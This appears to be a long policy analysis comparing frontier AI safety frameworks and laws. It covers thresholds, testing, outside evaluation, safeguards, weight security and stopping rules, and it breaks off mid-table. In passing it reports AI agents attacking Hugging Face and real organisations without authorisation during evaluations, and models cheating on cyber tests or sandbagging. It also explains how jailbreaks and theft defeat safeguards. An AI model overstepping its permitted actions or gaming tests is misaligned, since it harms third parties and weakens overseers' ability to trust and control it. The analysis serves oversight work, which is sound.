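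Anthropic's approach differs between its documents. To comply with SB 53, it publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyber offence and sorts models' capabilities into tiers. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, calls this framework a weaker alternative to the Responsible Scaling Policy and says it has no binding provisions on internal use; Mowshowitz reproduces his list of complaints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. But California can enforce the framework, so its cyber tiers may matter more in court than anything in the voluntary policy.

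Anthropic also wants lawmakers to treat cyber as a catastrophic risk. Its June 2026 proposal would give developers legal obligations on four categories of risk, including offensive cyber operations (Anthropic, 2026). Mowshowitz finds it odd that the company still leaves cyber out of the core threats in its risk reports, although he understands the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own.

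Someone comparing frameworks with a single yes-or-no column for "cyber" could justify either answer for the same company, depending on whether "yes" means that a document names the risk, sets a threshold for it, or attaches a safeguard. A separate column for each would help. Each entry would also need to cite its document and version.

### Expected harm as a common unit

Anterola and colleagues, two of them based at Brown University and the French AI safety centre CeSIA, tried to convert the companies' wording into quantities that outsiders could compare. For biology and cyber, where the worry is that people will misuse a model, they start with expected harm:

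expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They calculate this with and without the model, and the difference is the harm the model adds.

Here is an invented example. Without the model, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at some kind of fraud. They succeed 2% of the time, and each success costs the victim $1 million, so the expected harm is $20 million a year. With the model, they make 1,500 attempts and succeed 3% of the time, which raises the expected harm to $45 million. Of the $25 million increase, $10 million comes from the original 1,000 attempts succeeding more often and $15 million from the 500 new attempts.

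Added harm also depends on who can use the model, so Anterola and colleagues multiply it by a factor for the type of release. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers. It rises to 2 for weights that anyone can download, because users can copy the model and remove its safeguards. In the invented example, releasing the weights would raise the added harm from $25 million to $50 million, while restricting the model to vetted customers, with a factor of 0.01, would cut it to $250,000. The factor must apply only to the $25 million, not the whole $45 million, because restricting the model would not stop the frauds that happened without it.

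### Cyber: workable but uncertain

The cyber calculation starts from an external estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues divide this total among ten kinds of attack. For ransomware and similar break-ins at large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed and cost $4 million each. They estimate that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add 5,000 attempts, 60% of them successful, causing $12 billion in extra harm. Across all ten kinds of attack, the extra harm comes to $67.9 billion a year if the model is open to the public.

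| Who can use the model | Release factor | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's servers | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

Some factors vary by attacker because a restriction works better against some than others. Vetting would exclude most amateurs, but a government's hackers could pose as a legitimate company.

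Anterola and colleagues compare these results with $1 billion a year, a figure taken from SB 53. To stay within it, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. The comparison is loose, as the paper acknowledges, because the statute concerns property damage in a single incident. A million separate frauds of $1,000 each would total $1 billion, but none would come near the legal definition. Almost $50 billion of the $67.9 billion comes from high-volume crime of this kind, such as phishing and fake business emails.

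The 60% success rate is also doubtful. It comes from ten attempted attacks on the simulated network, six of which were completed, and real companies have defenders who react. When Anterola and colleagues instead multiply estimates for each stage of such an attack, they get 8.4%, and they do not resolve the discrepancy.

The calculation ignores the help that AI gives defenders, which makes the total too high. It also counts only new attempts and assumes that existing attackers do not improve, which makes the total too low. If existing attackers also used the model and their success rate rose from 50% to 60%, ransomware and similar break-ins at large companies would add $32 billion instead of $12 billion. In the invented fraud example, including existing attackers' improvement would raise the result from $15 million to $25 million.

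A more basic problem is that the dollar total hardly separates dangerous models from weaker ones. The same method gives $49.9 billion for a model that never completes the simulated attack, still about fifty times the $1 billion limit.

Anterola and colleagues propose as a minimum that stronger safeguards should apply once a model can complete the full 32-step attack with a fixed amount of computing power, rather than basing the threshold on dollar amounts. No model had done so before 2026. The amount needs to be fixed because models get further with more computing power, so a developer could otherwise stay below the threshold by giving the model little of it during testing.

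To prevent one lucky run from deciding the result, they also require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. This doesn't work with the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose, because its lower end is above zero whenever there is at least one success. One success in ten gives a lower end of about 0.25%, so a single lucky run would still trigger the safeguards. Requiring a lower end above 1% would solve the problem, because it would then take at least two successes in ten to trigger them.

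The method is workable because anyone can see each assumption and replace it. But Anterola and colleagues say that they assumed the division among attack types, the added attempts and the release factors, and that nobody should base a release decision on these assumptions without independent validation. Their firmest conclusion is that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add more than $1 billion a year in harm across their full range for total cybercrime, though this also depends on the assumed increase in attacks.

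### Biology: too little evidence for a number

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues set out the same formula but do not put numbers into it. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is no useful record of attempts, success rates or casualties. Experts can estimate all three, but nobody can check those estimates against records of real attacks, whereas researchers can do so for cybercrime because it happens constantly.

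The chance of success is also hard to estimate because an attacker must complete several stages, from planning to release. Suppose, for illustration, that a group has a 50% chance of planning an attack correctly and then a 1% chance of completing the practical work that follows, for an overall chance of 0.5%. A model that made the planning perfect would raise this only to 1%, because the practical work would remain just as hard.

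This is somewhat reassuring, since language models so far help most with information and planning. Anterola and colleagues think the reassurance may not last, because laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design could make the practical stages easier too. Attackers may also have several ways to get through a stage, in which case treating it as a single obstacle underestimates their chance of success.

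Existing studies do not provide the missing number. In 2024, RAND, an American research organisation, found no statistically significant difference in viability between attack plans produced by teams with an AI model and those produced by teams with only the internet. But the models were much weaker than today's, and RAND scored whole plans instead of separate stages. In Anthropic's trials with later models, participants' scores nearly doubled with AI help, but the samples were small and Anthropic published no margins of error.

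Anterola and colleagues therefore describe a biological minimum that could be used once the evidence exists, but they do not claim that anyone could use it now. It would apply when a simulation combining experts' estimates showed a large enough rise in the chance of success, and when that rise came from the practical stages.

Their threshold is also much higher than the legal one. A biological threshold set at the scale of COVID-19 would exclude an attack that killed several thousand people, even though California law counts such an attack as catastrophic.

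### Automated AI research: a limit on the rate of progress

For AI that speeds up AI research, Anterola and colleagues use the rate of progress instead of a count of attempts, because this capability does not lead to one particular kind of attack. The companies already use the rate of progress. Anthropic's threshold is met if the rate at which AI capabilities improve doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause, or if a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at competitive cost. OpenAI's is met if a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's is met if progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

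If "several months" in OpenAI's threshold means three, the OpenAI and Anthropic thresholds amount to the same extra progress. Anthropic's threshold, double the earlier rate for a year, produces two years of progress in one, a gain of twelve months. OpenAI's, five times the earlier rate for three months, produces fifteen months of progress in three, also a gain of twelve. Anterola and colleagues propose the OpenAI version as a common minimum, set at five or more times the earlier trend for at least three months.

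The Epoch Capabilities Index measures progress by combining many benchmarks into one score. On Anthropic's version of the index, the score of its best model rose from 145 to 161 in the 134 days between the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, or about 43.6 points a year. That is about 2.7 times the earlier rate of about 16.4 points a year, well short of five times.

Unlike the dollar figures for cyber, this calculation needs few assumptions and can be repeated by other people. But the proposed common minimum is very permissive. The two thresholds match only if the faster progress lasts exactly a year in one case and three months in the other. A company that advanced at three times the old rate for five years would gain ten extra years of progress. If AI was the cause, the company would cross Anthropic's threshold but never reach the proposed common minimum.

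The index also shows an acceleration only after it has happened. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic reported in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for AI research, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Its safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both can be true, because the report is about one model and the filing is about where the company expects its research to go. Anthropic's threshold can be met on expectations because it covers a doubling that the company observes or expects, whereas the proposed common minimum would be met only after the acceleration appeared in the scores.

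### Common minimums or each developer's own thresholds

One argument for common minimum thresholds is that companies often rely on private tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold or whether one company's threshold is stricter than another's. Another is that if one company adopts a weaker threshold, its competitors come under pressure to match it or fall behind.

The companies accept much of this argument. Anthropic says it no longer promises industry-wide safeguards on its own because of how other developers behave, and it recommends that countries harmonise their standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom. Google DeepMind says its framework will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

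SB 53 may even make the problem worse. Because the law holds developers to their own frameworks, a company that writes an exact, cautious threshold takes a legal risk that a competitor with a vaguer threshold avoids. A common minimum would reduce this disadvantage, because that competitor would have to meet an exact standard too.

The argument for separate thresholds is that nobody yet knows enough to write good common ones. Anthropic corrected the wording of its biological threshold within about a month of the April version. Legislators would probably have needed much longer, and every developer would have had to work with the faulty text in the meantime. Microsoft prefers descriptive thresholds for a similar reason, according to METR, which quotes the company as saying that they offer flexibility while understanding of the risks is still developing. Fixed tests also become too easy as models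 improve. Leading models already score about 93% on Cybench, an older set of hacking tasks, so a limit based on it would no longer distinguish between them.

Companies could also become unwilling to do more than the minimum, although Anterola and colleagues intend their minimum to let any developer be stricter. This risk is greatest where the minimum is as low as the one for AI research.

These objections are stronger against common numerical thresholds than against common tests. In cyber, regulators could require every frontier developer to run the same simulated attack with the same computing budget and report the result, without first agreeing on a dollar value. Under such a requirement, the results for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have been directly comparable from the start. In biology, a numerical threshold set in law today would be close to arbitrary, so agreeing on a shared trial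 would have to come first.

No authority can enforce a shared threshold yet. Anterola and colleagues think the EU Code or a successor to SB 53 could provide that power. Until then, a company that dislikes its result on a common test can still decide that the result falls below its own threshold.

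## Testing models, and who does the testing

A capability threshold is useful only if someone tests the model in time and tries hard to find the dangerous ability. Nearly all the frontier documents call for some testing, but they differ on when and how thoroughly to test. METR found rules on timing in nine of twelve company policies and commitments to capability elicitation in seven. The documents agree even less on whether anyone outside the company should take part.

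### Kinds of test

Developers mostly test for the abilities their thresholds describe, although some also test whether a model can deceive people or undermine their control over it. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an overview by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes three common methods, which differ in cost and in the strength of their evidence.

A relative assessment compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer already considers safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology, the developer has some reason to think it is no more dangerous in that area. The method is weaker when the scores are similar. A developer might accept any model that scores up to 3% higher than the last one, then use the new model as the next reference. After ten models, scores could be 34% above the original reference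 without anyone having run a deeper test.

A bottleneck assessment tests a skill that experts think most attackers lack, such as practical laboratory work. A threat simulation covers much more of an attack. For example, some novices might attempt a simulated series of weapon-making steps with the model and others without it, and researchers would then compare the two groups' success rates.

The Forum describes moving to a more demanding method when a simpler one cannot rule out danger, although developers may combine methods in practice. Any of the three methods would satisfy a rule that requires only "an evaluation".

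### When developers must test

Under the Seoul commitments, companies assess risks before they deploy a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training, which leaves the earlier assessments to the company's discretion. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, but it doesn't set a schedule for testing during training.

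The table paraphrases the testing rules in the EU Code and in the versions of three company frameworks that METR coded. "Effective compute" means training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods.

| | Anthropic (version 2.2, since replaced) | OpenAI (version 2) | Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a test | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements, since the last full assessment | A new or changed deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold | Regular testing, plus tests of models that may show an exceptional jump in ability | Points that the signatory sets during development; market release |
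| Longest interval | Six months of improvements | None | None | Six months, for a signatory's most capable models on the market |
| Effort to bring out ability | A version without safety training, with the resources of a realistic attacker | The best available tools and settings, with a version that hardly ever refuses | "Appropriate" tools and other additions | State of the art, matching what likely misusers could do |
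| Evidence outside the company | Published summaries | Published results | Information for governments if a model reaches a threshold and poses a serious unreduced risk | A report to the AI Office |

All four texts identify who must act and roughly what they must do, so they differ mainly on the other three parts of the test for measurability. Anthropic's old rule comes closest to passing because it has numerical triggers, though the company calculates effective compute itself and outsiders cannot easily check the result. Numbers also make failures visible, as when Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished one round of evaluations three days later than an earlier version of its policy allowed.

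Google DeepMind says only that it intends to test "regularly", so nobody could identify a three-day delay. OpenAI's trigger is more specific, but the company itself decides whether a model has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, before the test that would show whether it was right. The Code lets signatories choose their own trigger points during development, but the AI Office can read them. The Office can also easily check the six-month limit, because signatories must send it an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months.

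OpenAI and Google DeepMind once had numerical triggers for testing too. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, included a test whenever effective compute doubled. Google DeepMind's, from 2024, aimed for one at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. If effective compute grew 24-fold, the compute triggers would lead to four tests at OpenAI, two at Anthropic under its fourfold rule, and one at Google DeepMind.

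A new training method or better tools can make a model much more capable with little additional compute, which is an argument for abandoning such numbers. But replacing them with "regularly" doesn't solve that problem. A rule could keep a maximum interval and also require a test after any unexpected jump in capability.

### Testing before release can be too late

Most of these rules were designed around public release, but the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. The company's ideal is a safety case, a full evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

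OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides development into research, internal use and external release. OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage, and requires a safety review before the next. These stages give a much clearer trigger for testing than "a plausible chance". Passing still depends on judgement, because the combined protections must be "sufficient" for the model's abilities and access. The company's advisory group and board committee "may" review the decisions, so readers can't assume they always do.

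Three US federal agencies made a similar recommendation in October 2026, when they published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices include a structured risk assessment before a training run, evaluation or deployment begins. Developers would therefore assess the danger of running a test as well as the danger the test is meant to measure.

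### Why two results may not be comparable

A model may be able to explain how to make a poison but be trained to refuse. Testing that model measures its refusal training more than what it can do, so OpenAI's framework and version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy both call for testing a version that rarely refuses. The Frontier Model Forum also advises developers to check for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms.

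Test results also depend on how much computing power testers let an AI agent use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, usually with their developers' cooperation, has studied these limits. Its *Updates on AISI's work* reports that raising them changes both the ability that testers measure and how fast the most capable models appear to improve.

The number of attempts can have an equally large effect. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is

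chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose two developers test the same model on the same hacking task, and it has a 20% chance of success on each attempt. The first developer allows one attempt. The second allows ten and counts any success, which raises the chance to 89%. If both set their threshold at 50%, the model would fall below it in the first developer's test and above it in the second's. Both could truthfully report that they had evaluated the model before deployment.

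Developers choose different tasks, tools and pass marks, and they have to decide what counts as success. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Counting a success achieved by cheating may overstate the model's hacking ability, but discarding it may miss a real ability to find loopholes. Either choice is defensible, but results are comparable only if testers make the same one.

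If developers publish every setting, including the test questions, those questions may appear in later training data, and a model could then score well by reproducing the answers. Some questions about weapons are also dangerous to publish. An outside tester or auditor could check the confidential details instead.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

An outside tester gives the model tasks and records what it can do. This requires access to the model, preferably without its safeguards, and enough computing power to test it properly. An auditor checks whether the company ran the tests it promised, reported them accurately and acted on the results, and needs internal records and access to staff to do so.

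Compliance audits and model tests cannot replace each other. An auditor could correctly find that a company followed a framework that required very little, and a tester could find a dangerous ability in a model whose developer had followed every rule.

Comparisons often use "third-party evaluation" for both outside tests of models and outside audits of developers. CSIS discusses the two under one heading, which makes sense for tracing the political argument but can mislead a reader who is counting requirements. The White House Accord is closer to an audit requirement, because its outside auditor or evaluator checks whether the company's internal controls work. A company could probably satisfy it without letting outsiders run biological or cyber tests on its models.

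### How the duty disappeared from two laws

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom commissioned a report on frontier AI policy. The report, published in June 2025, proposed outside evaluation of models. SB 53 did not originally require any outside check. In July 2025, legislators added a requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they were following their own safety protocols, but the legislature removed it before passing the bill.

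New York's RAISE Act originally required outside evaluation, but the requirement was dropped after what CSIS calls fierce opposition. Both final laws require developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, but don't require them to use any. The pending Massachusetts bill takes the same approach.

Illinois kept the duty in SB 315. Michigan's pending bill also contains it, but CSIS warns that legislators could still weaken or remove it.

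In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them but lets them do so internally. The Code goes further by requiring signatories to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the signatory cannot find qualified evaluators. Industry representatives objected that even this limited duty exceeded what the Act requires.

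The exception for a failed search is easier to check than the exception for similar models. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a proper search, and a signatory that finds no evaluator must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The AI Office can examine a developer's argument that two models are similar enough, and it has already asked about independent evaluation in its first information requests.

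### Arguments over outside testing

The main argument for outside testing is that a developer testing its own model chooses the tasks, the budget and the pass mark, and also profits from the model's release. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, says companies should not "grade their own homework". Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister who created AISI, makes the same point in the Indian Express article *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

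Companies can reduce this conflict of interest by separating the people who test models from those who build them, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends. But both teams still work for the same company, which decides what to do with the results.

Government testers may also know things that companies do not. The AI Security Institute (AISI) argued in 2024 that state evaluators can use their national security expertise to assess risks. AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

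One objection is that few organisations can do this work well. AISI has about 100 staff and £360 million of government money, which makes it one of the largest public efforts. Its American counterpart was due to receive only about $10 million in 2026. If a law required outside tests before every major release, developers might have to wait for one of the few qualified teams or accept superficial tests. But outside testing can be quick. AISI released its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model.

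Another objection to outside testing is its cost, which can also make testers less independent. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has proposed an American body to test the most powerful systems before release. He expects industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive computing power and highly paid experts. A tester that depends on developers for funding has some reason to avoid upsetting them.

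Companies also have legitimate security concerns about outside testing. Each organisation with access to an unreleased model is another possible route for theft, and the test itself can cause harm. During a routine cyber evaluation at AISI in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident and later tightened its security. These risks are a strong reason to set security standards for outside testers, but not to leave testing to developers alone, since OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during the company's own tests.

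Companies could face many overlapping tests. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* warns of a confusing patchwork if every government develops its own evaluation rules. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both submitted models to AISI but objected that British and American testing methods differ. Their objection is a better argument for common procedures than for letting companies assess themselves.

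### Access depends on permission

Government testing is widespread but mostly voluntary. By June 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Britain's AISI has similar agreements but no legal power to make a company share a model.

Such access can be fragile. In September 2026, AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The White House had also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until after an American review. The next month, Britain's AI minister said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

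In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of legal access to models and of independent verification. The committee also found that, under a voluntary system, nothing guarantees action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe, a problem that access alone would not solve.

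*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes California's SB 53 as trusting companies to design their safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. It concludes that the state will need to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment. Without a stronger system, officials can confirm that a company published its test results but may struggle to tell whether the tests were any good.

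### Attempts to write common procedures

An international network of government institutes completed its first best-practice document on evaluation in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute (2026). The network has ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. If testers adopted the same procedures for setting budgets and counting attempts, institutes could use each other's results, and a developer might not have to repeat the test in every country.

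The AI Security Institute (AISI) began a broader effort with a statement on 12 October 2026. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out the practices AISI considers most urgent and argues that risks now appear earlier, during development. AISI says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements", but hopes that practices developed with industry could later inform formal technical standards.

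The AI Security Institute continued that work on 2 December with its *Technical primer* (2026), which explains monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. According to the primer, many monitoring techniques are new and researchers understand their limits poorly. This is a good reason to begin with guidance, but it also means that developers cannot yet demonstrate compliance with a finished standard.

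OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an industry standards body, an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), citing The Information, reports that in late September the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

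The companies based the plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American brokerage firms. But a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA, and most brokerage firms that deal with the public must be FINRA members. The companies originally wanted federal oversight of their authority too, but dropped it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

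Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to how a few companies might write them. Cohere has an interest in the outcome. Its policy contains fewer of METR's nine elements than any other, so common standards could require it to change more than its rivals. Still, his concern is reasonable because three large developers could choose tests that suit their own models or that smaller competitors cannot afford.

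The authority could make results comparable by giving every member the same tasks, computing budget and pass mark. But the reported plan does not specify how the authority would enforce its standards, so a developer that disliked them might be able to decline to join and keep using its own tests.

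## Safeguards, security of model weights and conditions for stopping

Once tests show that a model is dangerous, most frontier documents require its developer to limit how people can use it and to protect its weights. Some also require the developer to stop if those protections are inadequate. The security rules are the easiest to check, at least where they specify which attackers the developer must keep out. Rules on deployment safeguards seldom specify how well they must work, and most stopping rules let the developer decide whether to stop.

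### How deployment safeguards work

Developers usually start with refusal training, which rewards a model for declining harmful requests. Users can often get around it with a jailbreak, a prompt written to make the model answer anyway, so developers add other safeguards.

Anthropic's 2024 plan for more dangerous models described four layers of safeguards. The first was access control, under which most people would get the standard safeguards and vetted partners could get adjusted ones for work such as safety testing. The second was a set of filters that would check each prompt and score the answer while the model was writing it. The third was slower monitoring, in which a model that needs little compute would scan the traffic and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. In the fourth, the company would look for new jailbreaks and patch them quickly.

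Layered safeguards help because an attacker has to get past all of them. If refusal training stopped 90% of harmful requests and a filter independently stopped 90% of the rest, one in 100 would succeed. In practice the layers are not fully independent, since a jailbreak that works on a model may also work on a filter built from a similar model.

### How well the safeguards must work

All twelve company policies in METR's count include deployment safeguards, but among the passages METR quotes, only xAI's set a numerical limit. Before releasing a model, xAI requires it to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry on an internal test developed with the organisation SecureBio.

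An auditor could check that figure, but it offers limited reassurance. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 14 times would have a slightly better than even chance of getting an answer. If the model instead always answered one question in 20 and never the others, the danger would depend on which question it answered. xAI's other limit is looser still, requiring only that the dishonesty rate be below 50% on a test of whether models lie under pressure.

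Other companies describe the result they want in words. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required tests showing that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" dangerous help. Amazon and G42 use "reliable" and "reliably" in a similar way. An attacker may need only one good answer, so a safeguard could meet these standards and still let through enough help to cause harm. Microsoft aims to keep the remaining risk at its "medium" level, which for weapons still includes some help to an expert with doctoral-level training. OpenAI's framework requires the company to choose a measure of effectiveness and a pass mark for each safeguard, but lets it decide both release by release.

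In its current policy, Anthropic promises filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which it trained on a written set of rules about harmful content. An auditor with access to both the old and new filters could check this by running the same attacks on each.

Anthropic has also met a dated goal for testing its filters, which was to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished in October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. Anthropic has become better at attacking its own filters, but this doesn't show how strong they are, since a better attacker might find more holes.

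The law adds little precision. The EU Code requires "appropriate" mitigations, and SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it applies mitigations, without setting a level of performance. Legislators could specify the testing effort, such as the number of experts and the hours they spend trying to break through the safeguards, rather than a fixed pass rate, which would soon be out of date as attackers adapted.

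### Why theft defeats the other safeguards

Filters, monitoring and access controls run on the developer's servers, so they don't protect a stolen copy of the weights. A thief can also make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests by training it a little further. The developer cannot cut off the thief's access, patch the stolen copy or shut it down.

In 2024, RAND published a report on securing model weights that defined five security levels according to the attackers each should withstand.

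| RAND level | Attackers | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
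| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Each higher security level assumes an attacker with at least ten times the budget. A promise of "strong security" could mean any of these levels, so a developer that specifies one leaves little room for dispute about what it promised.

### Which documents specify a level

The table shows the attackers or security level that each document specifies. The comparison in the last column is approximate, except for Google DeepMind, whose framework uses levels in line with RAND's.

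| Document | What it specifies | Nearest RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | A recommended level for each capability threshold | 2 to 4 |
| Microsoft, high-risk models | Most cybercrime groups and insiders | 3 |
| xAI | A "motivated non-state actor" | 3 |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, most insiders and untargeted state programmes | 3 |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Its existing protections or better; roughly RAND's level 4 as a recommendation for the industry | 3 |
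| G42 | Four levels of its own, the highest against theft with state support | Up to 4 |
| OpenAI, High models | Six groups of practices, such as access management and auditing | None |
| Meta, critical-risk models | Protection as far as "technically feasible and commercially practicable" | None |
| NVIDIA | "Rigorous security protocols" | None |
| EU Code | "Adequate" protection, with a definition of the outside attackers | 3 |
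| SB 53 | A description of how the developer secures unreleased weights | None |

The Code's definition of outside attackers matches RAND's security level 3 almost exactly, though its main commitment sounds as vague as NVIDIA's. Google DeepMind's framework is less strict, recommending only level 2 for models that reach its weapons and cyber thresholds. A company that stopped at level 2 would have planned for an attack by one skilled person with $10,000, and would fall short of the Code.

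Google DeepMind's framework also has two exceptions that let the company accept a lower level of security. The first applies if that level matches the security of similar models elsewhere, and the second if the company judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. An outsider would need information about other companies' security to check the first.

Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic promises to adopt level 4 on its own. Google DeepMind recommends it for a model that could replace any of its AI research teams, but adds that the whole field must adopt it. Anthropic recommends roughly the same level for two of its thresholds, novel weapons and automated research. Relying on collective action makes some sense, since a state that wants a powerful model can steal it from whichever developer has the weakest defences, but it also gives each developer a reason to wait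 for the others.

In May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers its security standard covers. It explained that the weapons threat it had in mind involved many people using an unguarded model, that this was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. A comparison that records only whether each framework contains a given element would not show this change.

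Someone can also copy part of a model's ability without stealing its weights, by training another model on large numbers of its answers. This is called distillation. xAI's policy includes measures against it, but RAND's levels concern theft of the weights, so a developer could reach level 5 and still have some of its model's abilities copied.

### What an auditor would check

Anthropic's 2024 security plan shows how much of this an auditor could verify. Under the plan, anyone who needed access to the weights had to use a hardware key, give a reason and get another employee's approval, and the access had to be temporary. An auditor could sample entries from the access log and check for all four requirements. The plan also allowed only approved software on staff computers, so the auditor could try to run unapproved software. It included fake weights as bait for intruders, and the auditor could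 copy those and time how long the security team took to react.

If the auditor also hired a team to try to steal the weights under level 3 conditions, a successful theft would prove that the developer had not met level 3. A failed attempt would be weaker evidence that the developer had met it, because another team might be luckier or have an accomplice inside the company.

This kind of test becomes less practical at the higher levels, which are meant for the models that states would most want to steal. No private auditor can imitate 1,000 state hackers working for years, so a claim to have reached level 5 would rest mainly on the list of controls and on expert judgement.

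### Models with published weights

Some developers publish their model weights for anyone to download and adapt, so the level of security against theft matters only until release. Accordingly, SB 53's requirement on weight security covers only unreleased weights.

Publishing a model's weights makes most deployment safeguards unenforceable, and the developer cannot reverse it by deleting its own copy. The decision to release therefore has to rest almost entirely on what the model can do after other people have modified it. OpenAI's framework calls for tests with fine-tuning when the company plans to release the weights. Under Meta's policy, security measures for a moderate-risk model depend on the release strategy, while models above that level should not be released until safeguards reduce the risk. A company that publishes weights can follow such a policy, but it has to assess the risk correctly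 before release.

### Halting a release, halting training and shutting down

"Stopping" can refer to different decisions. A developer that halts a release keeps the model in the laboratory, where staff may still use it and others may steal it. A rule about releases alone would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Halting development means no longer training the model, or more capable ones, which also prevents new abilities from appearing. Shutting down a running model ends its work immediately, but only where the developer controls it.

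The following table compares the conditions for release and development in five policies. METR coded all of them except Anthropic's version 3.4, and found both conditions in each policy it coded.

| Policy | Halting a release | Halting development | What leaves the decision open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (replaced) | Withdraw the model if even interim measures are inadequate | Pause training of equally capable models until security meets the standard | Two executives could approve interim measures |
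| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors | The same | In other cases, the company "would strongly consider" a pause |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Hold back a High model until risks are "sufficiently minimized" | Halt at Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Leadership can accept the remaining risk |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Wait for internal approval of a safety case | Continue if the risk is acceptable | The conditions for acceptable risk are only examples |
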